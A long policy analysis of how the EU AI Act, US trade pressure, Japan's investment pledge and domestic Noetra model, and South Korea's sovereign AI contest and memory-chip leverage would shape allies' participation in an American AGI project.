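Suppose the US government supplied the model to the German defence ministry. Both sides would probably assume that the military exclusion applied, but its wording covers only "AI systems", not models. A model is the trained core of a product, while a system also includes the interface and other software around it. The research exclusions name both, so a court might treat the omission as deliberate. On a literal reading, the ministry's system would be exempt, but the US government would still have to give the EU documentation and risk assessments for the model inside it.

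There are good arguments against that reading. The Act also leaves member states' powers over national security untouched, without limiting this to systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 24* reproduces the reasons for the exclusion, which include the EU treaties and the special character of defence policy, and these apply to models as much as to systems. A provider also puts a model on the market only by supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", which may not describe a transfer between governments under a defence treaty.

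The Commission could reply that it was regulating an American supplier, not German security policy. It would be reluctant to start that dispute over a classified model, but a cautious ministry would still want the question settled in writing before it signed.

The word "exclusively" could cause more trouble in practice, because if the ministry lent its system to the police, the Act would apply to that use. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that the exception may have less effect than it seems to, partly because national security is hard to separate from public security.

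Selling the model to European hospitals would subject the Department of Energy to the Act's full set of duties. The department would have to appoint a representative in the EU, document the model, publish a summary of its training content and carry out the risk assessments required above the threshold. The exemption for foreign public authorities would not apply, because it covers only cooperation on law enforcement and justice. Some hospital systems, such as those that triage emergency patients, also count as high-risk and carry separate duties.

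A fine would have little effect on the US government. The department has almost no commercial turnover, so the fine would be capped at €15 million. Removal from the market would matter more, because hospitals would lose a service they relied on.

### Joining a project and selling its model

A European government could sign an agreement with Washington, pay its share and send its scientists without breaching the AI Act. People who claim the law blocks participation are confusing joining a project with putting the project's model on the EU market, which joining does not require.

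The law could still make joining less worthwhile for European governments. A government might join partly to get an AGI for its health service, but the Commission could then ask for access to the model, including its source code. Article 53 requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential, but the US government might not trust foreign officials with its most valuable technology on any terms. It could withhold the model from civilian users in Europe, leaving members there with only military uses and whatever research the project shared.

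Belfield's plan to license the weights to national bodies would not remove the difficulty. If the American project stayed out of the EU market and a German licence holder sold access to the model there, the licence holder would probably become the provider and would then have to document a training process that only the Americans fully understood. The European Commission's *General FAQ* refers to guidelines on joint development, which normally treat a consortium's coordinator as the provider. The coordinator of an American project would presumably be an American body.

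Analysts disagree about whether European rules would change the model itself. Schwab and colleagues cite Christoph, who argues that a developer can usually sell the same model everywhere and give European customers fuller documentation, although frontier models may become an exception. Iradukunda, whom they also cite, argues that the Code's safety measures apply to the model, so separate versions for each market would cost too much. If Christoph is right, Washington could satisfy Brussels mainly with paperwork. Washington would probably resist more strongly if Iradukunda is right, because Europeans could then influence how the project builds its AGI without a vote in it.

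### American pressure on European rules

Vice President JD Vance warned at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry" and said that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. His main examples were the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, and EU data protection law.

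The Trump administration then used trade to press its case. In November 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick told European ministers to change their digital rules if they wanted lower American tariffs on steel and aluminium. In December the US trade representative's office named Mistral among the European companies that might face fees or restrictions in retaliation. The State Department also barred the former commissioner Thierry Breton and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the United States. Breton had been responsible for the AI Act, but the department objected to alleged censorship under laws such as the DSA.

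Trade and technology talks became more closely linked in 2026. In the spring, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Brussels and Washington planned a joint body on how the EU applies its technology and competition rules to American companies. In return, Washington would cut tariffs on European machinery, special vehicles, steel and aluminium. The plan would have left the laws unchanged and relied on the Commission's freedom to decide how and when to enforce them.

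The Commission confirmed that it was discussing a technology dialogue but insisted that the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, were not up for negotiation. Jacob Helberg of the State Department told reporters in Brussels that a dialogue would help the two sides deal with their disagreements, particularly over the Digital Markets Act. Key4biz's *Dialogo Ue-Usa sul Digitale* predicted that softer treatment of American companies would extend to the AI Act, although the Commission had not said so.

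At the end of June, Roberto Viola led a delegation to Washington for what the Commission called a dialogue about a possible future dialogue. Trump had just renewed his tariff threats over digital services taxes, and the State Department had called Europe's plans for technological sovereignty "protectionist". According to the Armenian site mitk.am, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the EU and its members had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on their territory, and promised a quick and firm response if Washington acted against them.

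The agenda in Washington included AI, cybersecurity, chips and digital trade. Regnier did not rule out discussing foreign access to American models, since the ban on Anthropic's models was still partly in force. Europeans might therefore have been asking for access in the same meetings where Americans complained about EU rules. If Washington offered them a place in an AGI project, it could ask for weaker enforcement of those rules in return, and European governments would have to decide how much legal autonomy to give up.

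Brussels has taken a firm public line on other laws too. In a dispute over two laws on how companies report and manage their effects on human rights and the climate, a Commission spokeswoman told Washington that the EU's regulatory autonomy was not negotiable, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. But the EU had already weakened both laws under pressure from business, so a refusal to negotiate with Washington doesn't mean that a law will stay as it is.

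### Were the AI Act delays a concession?

The Digital Omnibus postponed a large part of the AI Act but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It is the main evidence for those who think the EU has given way on AI.

| Rule | Original date | Date under the Omnibus |
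|---|---|---|
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for those providers | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as sorting emergency patients | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | August 2026 | December 2026 |
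| Ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or of children | None | December 2026 |

The timing supports the view that the delays were a concession. The proposal came after months of American complaints and tariff threats, and days before Lutnick's visit to Brussels. The Financial Times also reported that month that Commission officials had been discussing changes to the AI Act with the Trump administration. The delays gave American companies that sell high-risk systems in Europe extra time, which Washington wanted.

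The European Union's official explanation is that the technical standards companies need to follow were late and some member states had not set up the authorities to supervise them, so keeping the original dates would have raised costs without good reason. The EU would have had a motive to say this if it had made a concession, but the standards were in fact late. In July 2025 more than 40 chief executives of European companies, including ASML, Airbus and Mistral, had also called for a two-year pause, and Sweden's prime minister had suggested a pause in June.

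The content of the Omnibus is the best evidence that it was not a concession to Washington. The duties that matter most to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as model developers stayed in force, and the Commission gained its power to fine them on schedule. The Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive supervision, with some exceptions, of systems that a company or corporate group builds on its own general-purpose model. Washington is very unlikely to have asked for this, since the office can investigate such companies, inspect their premises and fine them.

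European business pressure and slow preparation probably explain most of the delay, though American pressure may have made the delay easier to agree on. A real concession on frontier AI would be harder to spot, because the Commission could make one by enforcing slowly. The Commission took almost two years to fine Musk's platform X €120 million under the DSA, as InfoCom notes. If it were equally slow with an American AI developer, outsiders could not easily tell whether it was being careful or conceding to Washington.

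## How does Japan balance the American alliance with its own AI capacity?

Japan gives Washington much less to complain about than the EU does. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 sets no fines for developers and relies on government studies, guidelines and voluntary cooperation. Japan was among the first to join Pax Silica, and it has promised to finance up to $550 billion of projects in the United States. But it is also funding Japanese AI models, because officials worry about depending on American ones.

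### The cost of saying no

Japan relies on the United States for its defence under a treaty signed in 1960, and it hosts more American troops than any other country. It has no nuclear weapons, while its neighbours China, Russia and North Korea do. No American official appears to have publicly linked this protection to AI, but a Japanese cabinet would think hard before refusing to join a project that an American president considered vital to national security.

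The economic cost is easier to measure. In 2025 Washington agreed to limit its main tariffs on Japanese goods to 15 per cent in return for Japan's pledge of $550 billion in investment and loans. Ryosei Akazawa, the industry minister, says the deal cut the expected annual tariff bill of 5 trillion yen by more than 2 trillion. According to Jiji Press' *Japan to Keep Investment, Loan Commitment to U.S*, the government still intended to honour its pledge after Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, because President Trump could raise tariffs by executive order.

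### Who controls the $550 billion?

The *Memorandum of Understanding* that Japan and the United States signed on 4 September 2025 lists AI among the sectors for Japanese investment. A committee chaired by the US commerce secretary recommends investments to the US president, who chooses among them. Before making a recommendation, the committee consults a body with members from both countries, which can raise Japan's strategic and legal concerns but cannot block a project. After the president chooses, Japan has at least 45 business days to pay, and the United States or its nominee manages the investment.

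The two countries split the proceeds equally until each has received enough to cover scheduled repayments of Japan's money with interest. After that, the United States takes 90 per cent.

Japan may refuse to fund a project, but it would then lose the interest portion of its returns until the United States had recovered a sum equal to the money withheld. The president could also raise tariffs on Japanese goods to any rate he chose. The memorandum is not legally binding, and either government can end it by written notice, but the threat of tariffs makes leaving expensive for Japan.

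Chou, in an analysis for the Hudson Institute, considers this a powerful framework for advancing both countries' industrial and security interests. Japanese companies get some benefit, since the committee should choose them over comparable foreign suppliers where feasible. But Tokyo has agreed to fund investments that Washington chooses, and it can be consulted but has no veto. Belfield expects junior partners in an AGI project to get much the same terms. Japan agreed to these terms to avoid tariffs, though, so they are better evidence of what it will accept under pressure than of what it would choose.

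The first three rounds of Japanese investment don't entitle Japan to use an American AI model, and little of the money went to AI at first. The first round put $36 billion into oil, gas and raw materials, and the second put $73 billion into nuclear and gas power, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Pressorg24's *Япония вложит $550 млрд в США в обмен на более низкие пошлины*. Together they make up about a fifth of the pledge. The third round, in October 2026, moved closer to AI with two GlobalFoundries chip plants in New York State, costing up to $21 billion. Jiji Press' *U.S. Chip Project Significant for Japan-U.S. AI Edge* reports that Japanese state-backed lenders will help finance the first plant, which costs about $10 billion.

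SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, owned about 11 per cent of OpenAI at the end of 2025. It is also a founding partner in Stargate, the $500 billion American data centre programme announced in January 2025. SoftBank took responsibility for Stargate's finances and OpenAI for its operations. The Japanese government does not control SoftBank's investments, and a minority stake in OpenAI would not entitle Japan to a model that the US government had restricted.

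### How Japanese banks got Mythos

The two governments also signed a Technology Prosperity Deal in Tokyo on 28 October 2025. The *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025) sets out plans to promote exports of both countries' AI, from hardware to applications, to enforce controls on sensitive technology rigorously, and to have the two countries' AI testing institutes work together on measurement and standards. The deal commits no money, creates no legal obligations and does not promise access to frontier models.

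Japan obtained that access by asking the US Treasury. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its first Mythos model to only about 50 organisations. On 12 May executives from Japan's three largest banks, MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho, met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Tokyo. The American side signalled that it would consider their request for access favourably, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. The Japanese government had also asked Washington to let the banks use the model.

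Bessent promised access within two weeks. Anthropic granted it on 2 June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including the Japanese government and several financial institutions. Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* quotes Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama as saying that Japan was "very grateful". Major banks had already received OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model with similar abilities, according to Kyodo News' *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security*.

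When Washington imposed its ban ten days later, Katayama told reporters in Tokyo that the United States should explain it. She had also posted on X that nothing had changed for the Japanese government and banks, citing an agreement between her ministry and the US Treasury, according to Diario Libre's *Japón pide explicaciones a EE. UU. por restricciones de uso* (2026).

The most likely reason is that Japan was using the first Mythos model, which the ban did not cover. Neither government seems to have published the Treasury agreement, so it is unclear whether the agreement would have protected Japan from a wider ban. Bessent could help Japan obtain a model, but Commerce Secretary Lutnick controlled the export licences.

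Constantin (2026) reports in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* that Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, launched a model during the export ban as an alternative to Anthropic's. But the ban did not drive Japanese banks away from American suppliers. Amari (2026) reports in *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense* that they were still working with Google and Anthropic on cyber defence in August.

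### Why the government wants Japanese models

In its first AI Basic Plan, adopted in December 2025, the Japanese government warned that the country lagged behind even some smaller economies in AI development and that the gap was growing, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025). The AI Promotion Act requires the government to produce such plans, and the Cabinet approved a second on 14 July 2026, two weeks after Lutnick lifted the ban.

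*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) calls for Japan to avoid "excessive dependence on any particular country or company" and to strengthen its "negotiating power". Its goal is an open "AI Sovereignty" that leaves room for foreign models. Japan would use several models at once so that its services could keep running if one supplier failed. The government is trying this with GENAI, an AI service for officials meant to work with models from different developers. About 180,000 government employees already use AI.

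Language is one reason for building models at home. The government wants AI "based on Japan's culture and customs" and plans to expand the supply of high-quality Japanese-language training data. Industrial data matters more to its economic strategy. Japanese factories, hospitals and building sites have records of skilled work that American developers mostly lack. Officials hope to use these records to train specialised models, and they also worry that trade secrets could leak abroad.

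The government intends to keep using the most capable models in the meantime. It plans to use "highly capable frontier AI" to search critical government systems for flaws, and it currently depends mainly on American developers for that AI. It also wants greater autonomy in defence and critical infrastructure, where losing access to a model would do the most harm.

### Noetra and the robot model

The company Noetra is building Japan's main domestic AI project, a foundation model for robots and industry. A foundation model is a large general model that developers adapt for particular tasks. Noetra's is meant to process text, images, video and sound, and eventually to understand physical space well enough to guide machines. Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* reports that the industry ministry wants Japanese companies to have wide access to the model.

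Noetra has 44 investors, led by manufacturers. SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda are the core members, and the others include the three largest banks, the robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa, and Sakana AI. SoftBank is therefore backing both OpenAI and Japan's attempt to rely less on foreign AI. Takayuki Morita, NEC's chief executive, said in Noetra's announcement that unique Japanese models and a wider choice were critical for economic security.

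Tokyo controls its public spending on domestic foundational AI, unlike the $550 billion it has pledged to the United States. According to *Japan's $6 billion bet on domestic foundational AI* (Çelebi, 2025), the original plan was to provide about 1 trillion yen ($6.3 billion) over five years. The ministry has allocated 387.3 billion yen ($2.4 billion) up to March 2027. IDC (2026), a market research firm, calculates that this first allocation equals more than half of Japan's AI infrastructure market in 2025. But the American pledge is almost ninety times the size of the five-year plan, though it includes loans that Japan expects to recover.

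Noetra will first use computers that other companies operate in Japan. It then plans to install about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips in a data centre of roughly 140 megawatts (ChinaTechNews, *Japan to buy Nvidia Rubin chips to build an AI for robots*, 2026). Construction should begin in April 2027 and operations in June 2028. Noetra expects to have a model that handles text, images, video and audio by fiscal 2028, and one designed for the physical world by fiscal 2030. Its chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, who left SoftBank to run it, calls the project a "last chance" for Japan (Stan, *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan*, 2026).

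### What Japan would control

If Noetra succeeds, Japan will hold the weights of a model it can keep using without an American company's permission. Japan would still need American chips. The Commerce Department could delay the Rubin order or attach conditions to it, and could later refuse replacements. But once the chips were in Japan, a refusal would weaken Noetra gradually, whereas the June ban took Anthropic's models away overnight.

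| Layer | What Japan controls or could control | What still depends on the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial data | Records held by Japanese companies and public bodies | Little, if the data stays on Japanese-run systems |
| Robots and machinery | Design, manufacture and maintenance | American chips and software inside some products |
| Specialised models | Noetra's weights and the right to modify them | Chips for training and running the models |
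| Frontier general models | Choice of supplier, and fallback models | Continued access to American models |
| Data centres | Location, staff and daily operation | Nvidia chips, and licences to import them if Washington requires them |
| Chip production | Materials, equipment and the Rapidus factory | American technology used in production |

Rapidus is Japan's attempt to reduce its dependence on foreign chipmakers. The government has heavily subsidised the company, which was founded in 2022 and is building a factory in Hokkaido. It aims to begin mass production of two-nanometre chips, among the most advanced, in 2027. Brookings suggests that allies support Rapidus as one way to limit their exposure to American decisions.

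Rapidus would not make Japan independent even if it succeeded. Rapidus developed its manufacturing process with IBM, so its factory depends partly on American technology. It would also need customers with good AI chip designs and software that could replace Nvidia's. Noetra plans to use Nvidia chips for its first large cluster, so that project will be subject to American export rules even if Rapidus succeeds.

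### Has Tokyo used its bargaining power?

Japan supplies materials and tools that an American AGI project would need. Its companies make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits on chips, and are major suppliers of silicon wafers and chipmaking equipment. Withholding these would hurt American chip supplies, but it would also hurt Japanese exporters. Washington could also retaliate through its export rules, which cover some equipment made abroad with American technology.

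Robotics gives Japan less leverage. Brookings reports that China accounted for 54 per cent of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 and had about 4.5 times as many in use as Japan. Japanese robots could still be valuable in an American project that avoided Chinese suppliers, especially in hospitals, power grids and defence factories.

Japan has restricted exports of chipmaking supplies before. In 2019 it tightened controls on three chipmaking materials sold to South Korea, citing security, during a dispute over wartime forced labour. In 2023 it restricted exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment, broadly in line with American controls aimed at China. It has not similarly withheld materials or equipment from the United States, and there is no public sign that it threatened to during the June ban.

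The Japanese government describes its $550 billion investment pledge as a bargaining chip, and hopes that going ahead with the investments will protect Japan from new tariffs and encourage closer cooperation on economic security. The AI plan similarly aims to make Japan indispensable without threatening to cut anyone off. Brookings also advises against using chip supplies to apply pressure, because doing so would invite the confrontation that allies want to avoid.

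### Division of labour, or delayed dependence?

Japanese officials favour what the AI plan calls a "division of roles with like-minded countries". American companies could supply the most capable general models, while Japan supplied chip materials, robots and specialised models. Each country would need the other, and Japan would avoid spending enormous sums on a general model that might always be second-rate. The Technology Prosperity Deal supports this arrangement by promoting both countries' AI abroad.

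Sceptics think the division of labour leaves Japan too weak. Brookings describes Japan's data, robots and applications as a source of leverage, "not compute sovereignty", and warns that foreign platforms may become too embedded to replace. In *Trustworthy AI Is the Goal in the Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), the Daiwa Institute of Research points to shortages of computing power and private investment, and doubts that Japan yet has what it needs to keep developing and running competitive models.

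The disagreement is largely about whether specialised models will remain useful as general models improve. If robots need years of data from real factories, Japanese companies will have data that Americans cannot easily reproduce. Noetra still has to persuade rival manufacturers to contribute it. Brookings suggests federated training, in which each company trains a shared model on its own site and sends back only the changes to the model, so raw data never leaves the factory.

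If an American AGI could learn the same skills quickly from simulation or a little data, Noetra's advantage would shrink. Japan would then do best to bargain early, but Noetra's cluster is due to start running in June 2028, which may be after the most important terms have been settled.

For now the division of labour suits Tokyo, and its conduct suggests that it would take a junior role in an American project if it could keep Noetra. Forethought's limit of 10^27 computing operations on unapproved training runs might constrain Noetra. IDC estimates that Noetra's cluster will be at least 30 times as powerful as Japan's leading AI computing platform. Running at a third of its theoretical speed, the cluster could reach the limit in roughly three months. Tokyo would therefore have reason to ask for an exemption for industrial models before signing.

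## What does South Korea want from American AI?

South Korean officials want their country to have its own general AI model, whereas Japanese officials are mostly content to leave the largest ones to American companies. Since June 2025, the South Korean government has been running a contest to find a domestic model. Washington also needs South Korea's chipmakers, SK Hynix and Samsung, which make most of the fast memory in American AI chips.

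### A contest for a national model

The science ministry pledged about 530 billion won ($390 million) to the Sovereign AI Foundation Model project in 2025. The project aimed to build a Korean model with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The ministry lends each team Nvidia chips, and a team that fails a round loses them.

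The five starting teams were LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. The ministry had planned to drop one in January 2026 but dropped two, Naver Cloud and NC AI. It then offered a place to a replacement. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) reports that neither eliminated team wanted it, and another start-up, Motif Technologies, took the place.

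In the second round, which ended in August, benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and users' opinions for 25. The ministry eliminated Motif even though its model outscored every other model from outside the United States and China on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several difficult tests. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said Motif's model was less usable than the others, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI* (2026). Each remaining company was to get about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the rest of the year, up from roughly 768. The ministry will choose two finalists in February 2027.

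### How far behind are the Korean models?

In January the best Korean model scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis index and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 51. By August Motif had scored 47 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 63, according to Lee Kyung-tae's *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출*. In seven months, the best Korean score rose from 63 to 75 per cent of the American one. The Korean model would have needed about 60 points to reach the original target.

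But the ministry eliminated the team that scored 47. It said only that all four teams scored at least 31, so the three survivors were between 16 and 32 points behind Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis has since revised the index, and its newer scores are not comparable with these.

LG has since improved its model. In November it made K-EXAONE 2.5 free to developers and claimed a gain of more than 70 per cent across 24 measures in eight weeks. On LG's own tests of how well models carry out tasks, it narrowly beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a lightweight Chinese model, on three of four, and lost to another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, on three of four. Lee Seung-woo notes in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다* that LG did not compare it with DeepSeek's best model or publish its scores in Korean. So even on a developer's own figures, the Korean survivors are competing with Chinese models rather than the most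 advanced American ones.

### What counts as a Korean model?

The contest was supposed to produce models that Koreans had built from scratch, but the teams and their critics disagreed about what "from scratch" meant. In January critics found that Naver's model used the vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen to turn images into data it could process. Naver had kept the encoder's trained weights. It argued that the core of the model was its own work and that borrowing a standard component was good engineering. The ministry ruled that teams could use published designs but had to train the weights themselves from scratch, and that Naver had not met this requirement.

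Upstage faced a more serious accusation, that it had copied its model from the Chinese company Zhipu. It showed its training records in public, and the rival executive who had made the claim apologised. Motif went furthest in building its own technology. It developed its own architecture, tokenizer (which splits text into units for the model) and even the low-level code that runs on the chips, according to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다*.

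The ministry's rule protects Korea's ability to train the next model if foreign developers stop publishing theirs. It does little to protect Korea from being cut off, because nobody in Beijing or Washington can switch off weights that a Korean company has already downloaded. The rule may also reassure a defence ministry that worries about hidden flaws in Chinese components. Most businesses seem less concerned. Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon admitted in a Facebook post in September that many workplaces still used Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

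### Seoul's response to the June ban

On 2 June 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos to several Korean organisations, including Samsung, SK Telecom and the government's internet security agency. The American ban cut them off ten days later, according to *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026). A Korean official said only that the government was checking the facts and discussing its response under the Office of National Security. The practical loss was small because the companies had not yet made serious use of Mythos (Kyunghyang Shinmun, *미 앤트로픽 AI 수출통제에 한국 '글래스윙 참여'도 제동*).

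The press was less restrained. The Dong-Ilbo's *Who controls access to AI?* (2026) warned that South Korea could now be the target of American restrictions, whereas in 2019 allies had to enforce restrictions on sales to Huawei. It recommended Korean models for defence and government, several foreign suppliers for everything else, and a position in the supply chain as hard to replace as ASML's. Sung Kim, who has a commercial interest in the matter as chief executive of Upstage, wanted Korea to become as self-reliant as it could, according to Business Standard's *Restrictions on Anthropic underscore need for sovereign AI*.

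On 16 July, after Washington had lifted the controls, President Lee Jae-myung compared relying on Mythos to letting someone else guard your front gate, since a guard in a bad mood might throw it open and leave. He said in a meeting that Korea should prepare as if its access would be blocked (Seo Hyo-bin, 2026, *李대통령 "미토스 접근 막힌다고 보고 대비해야"*). Bae replied that the country's existing models could not cope with threats of that kind. OhmyNews' *배경훈 "GPU 1만 장 지원하면 우리도 '미토스급' AI 만든다"* reports his claim that Korean developers could match Mythos if they had about 10,000 chips. No Korean team has trained a model on that scale, so the claim is untested.

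### Did the ban bring more money?

On 1 September the cabinet approved a budget that raised the science ministry's AI spending by 84 per cent, to 9.4 trillion won ($7 billion), according to Seo (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입*. Half of it, 4.7 trillion won, is for a new frontier AI project, separate from the existing contest, that will start in March 2027. Of this, about 3.9 trillion won will pay for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and the rest for training data, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*.

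The National Assembly passed the budget on 2 December. The ministry published only a short outline afterwards, as SBS complained, and the outline does not list the frontier project separately. It does include 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and training people (The Korea Times, *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year*, 2026), so the project seems to have survived largely intact.

The government's change of mind probably came before the June ban. Ryu dates it to April, when Anthropic revealed the first Mythos and showed how far ahead the Americans were. An opposition member of parliament says the ministry sent finance officials a draft budget on 29 May, two weeks before the ban (Seo, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐"*). The draft is not public and may have contained a smaller project or none. But ministers have since used the ban to defend the spending. When Ryu announced the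 August results, he cited export controls as a reason Korea needed powerful models of its own.

The government will buy a stake in the frontier project instead of giving grants, and it wants private investors to match its money. Parliamentary critics put the total at 16 trillion won, 11 trillion of it private. The ministry first considered giving the work to the contest's two winners, but it feared accusations of favouritism and decided to invite new bids.

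Korean experts doubt that the country needs both projects. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026) quotes Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University, who expects companies and public bodies to abandon the contest's models if a better Korean one appears. Bae answers that factories and offices often need something cheaper and more specialised than a frontier model.

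Officials also describe the two projects' aims differently. President Lee told parliament in November that he wanted "world-leading performance" (The Straits Times, *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027*). A month earlier, Ryu had called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with American companies and set the best Chinese open models as the target (Ahn Se-jun, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것"*, 2026). Ryu's target fits the budget better, since the frontier project's 10,000 Rubin chips are little more than a third of what Noetra plans to install in Japan, and American developers have far more.

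The Korean project aims for the level of Chinese models, which Koreans can already download. Brookings thinks these models weaken the commercial case for building another expensive general model. The case for the project therefore has to rest on security and on keeping the ability to train such models in Korea.

### What Washington offers and what it asks for

South Korea signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States on 29 October 2025, a day after Japan signed one. The Korean deal covers much the same topics as the Japanese one and is also non-binding. Neither it nor the San Francisco Declaration, which South Korea also signed, guarantees access to frontier models.

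The trade deal involves far more money. Korea promised $350 billion of investment in return for a 15 per cent tariff on most of its goods. Of this, $150 billion is for shipbuilding and $200 billion is cash for projects that Washington selects. Seoul argued that paying too fast could destabilise its currency, and won a limit of $20 billion a year. Japan signed first and has no such limit, so a junior partner with a good reason can improve its terms by holding out. But in January 2026 President Trump threatened to raise the tariff to 25 per cent because the National Assembly had not yet approved the deal.

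American companies have offered Korea chips and customers. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 AI chips to the country, including 50,000 for the government and the rest mainly for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK to supply memory for its Stargate data centres, and discussed building data centres in Korea. Samsung and SK therefore both supply American AI companies and buy American chips, while SK is also competing in the project meant to reduce Korea's dependence on American AI.

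Washington's complaints are mostly about rules that affect its technology companies. In a joint statement of November 2025 Korea promised not to discriminate against them in its laws on online platforms, and to make it easier to send data abroad. Three disputes lie behind this promise:

- **Platforms.** Korean politicians have proposed competition rules for the largest online platforms. American officials say these would burden Google and Apple while Chinese rivals escaped.
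- **Maps.** Google first asked in 2007 to take detailed map data abroad. Seoul long refused, on the grounds that the maps could help North Korea to find military sites, and agreed in February 2026 only on security conditions.
- **Cloud security.** Korea requires suppliers of its more sensitive public systems to keep them physically separate from those of other customers. By 2025 Microsoft, Google and Amazon had qualified only for the lowest of three security levels.

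The cloud rule matters most for an AGI project. If the model ran only in shared American data centres, Korean ministries might not be able to use it for sensitive work. Washington could ask Seoul to relax the rule as a condition of joining, or Seoul could ask for a copy that ran on separate machines in Korea.

### Korea's hold on memory chips

AI chips spend much of their time waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens the wait by stacking memory chips beside the processor and linking the stack to it through thousands of connections. Nvidia's most advanced processors need HBM to train frontier models.

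Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in large quantities. In the third quarter of 2025, SK Hynix had about 57 per cent of the market by revenue, Samsung 22 per cent and the American company Micron 21 per cent, according to the research firm Counterpoint. Samsung has since begun selling the newest generation, HBM4, so the split between the two Korean companies has probably changed, but together they still appear to supply most of the world's HBM. An American AGI project could not easily replace them within a year or two, because new factories take longer than that to build.

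Lim Jong-in of Korea University argued after the June ban that Korea should use this strength to become a trusted partner with secure access to American models. President Lee seems to agree, though he presents it as an offer, not a threat. In San Francisco on 24 July, eight days after his remark about the gate, he promised that Korea would be a trustworthy producer of AI chips and an irreplaceable part of the supply chain, according to Park Ji-won (2026), *李 '샌프란시스코 AI 선언' 통해*.

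Withholding HBM would hurt Korea badly. Chips made up about a quarter of its exports in 2025, and Micron would use any gap in supply to win customers, who might not return to Korean suppliers. Korean companies themselves looked for other suppliers when Japan restricted chipmaking materials in 2019. The 10,000 Rubin chips that Seoul wants for its own frontier project also contain HBM, so an embargo on Nvidia could delay them.

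Washington could retaliate against a Korean embargo on memory chips by imposing tariffs on the country's chips, or by refusing the licences that let Samsung and SK Hynix bring American equipment into their Chinese factories. It also has leverage from the roughly 28,500 troops it keeps in South Korea to deter the North. The two chipmakers are private companies with contracts to honour, and they would lobby hard against an embargo. There is no public sign that Seoul threatened one in June, and such a threat would be credible only in an extreme case. In ordinary negotiations, Korea's memory chips are more useful as a reason for Washington to invite it early and treat it well.

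### Independence, bargaining power or a fallback?

President Lee has said that Korea is building its own AI to avoid subordination to the United States and China, and that he wants more equal partnerships with other middle powers. But his government's plans rely on American hardware and aim for a model weaker than the best American ones. Koreans are also keen users of American AI. The country ranked 12th of 116 in Claude use per head, according to Mail.ru's *Anthropic открывает офис в Сеуле*, and Anthropic has opened an office in Seoul.

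The evidence for a fallback is stronger. On 15 December, the government plans to launch "AI for All", a free chatbot and assistant for the whole population. SK Telecom, KT and Kakao will run it, and at least half of their AI services must use Korean models, according to Báo Mới's *Dự án 'AI toàn dân'*. If Washington cut off access again, Koreans could still get help with a benefit claim. The security model that Bae promised for this year would also give the country some defence against cyberattacks, though he says Korean models are not yet good enough to handle the worst attacks.

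Bargaining power is the other plausible aim, and it explains why Seoul would pay for a general model when it could download a Chinese one. A country that can train a fairly good model loses less by refusing an American offer, so it can ask for more. South Korea's memory chips also strengthen its position. But Korean ministers have not described the frontier project as a bargaining tool, and fear of falling behind is a large part of why it is funded.

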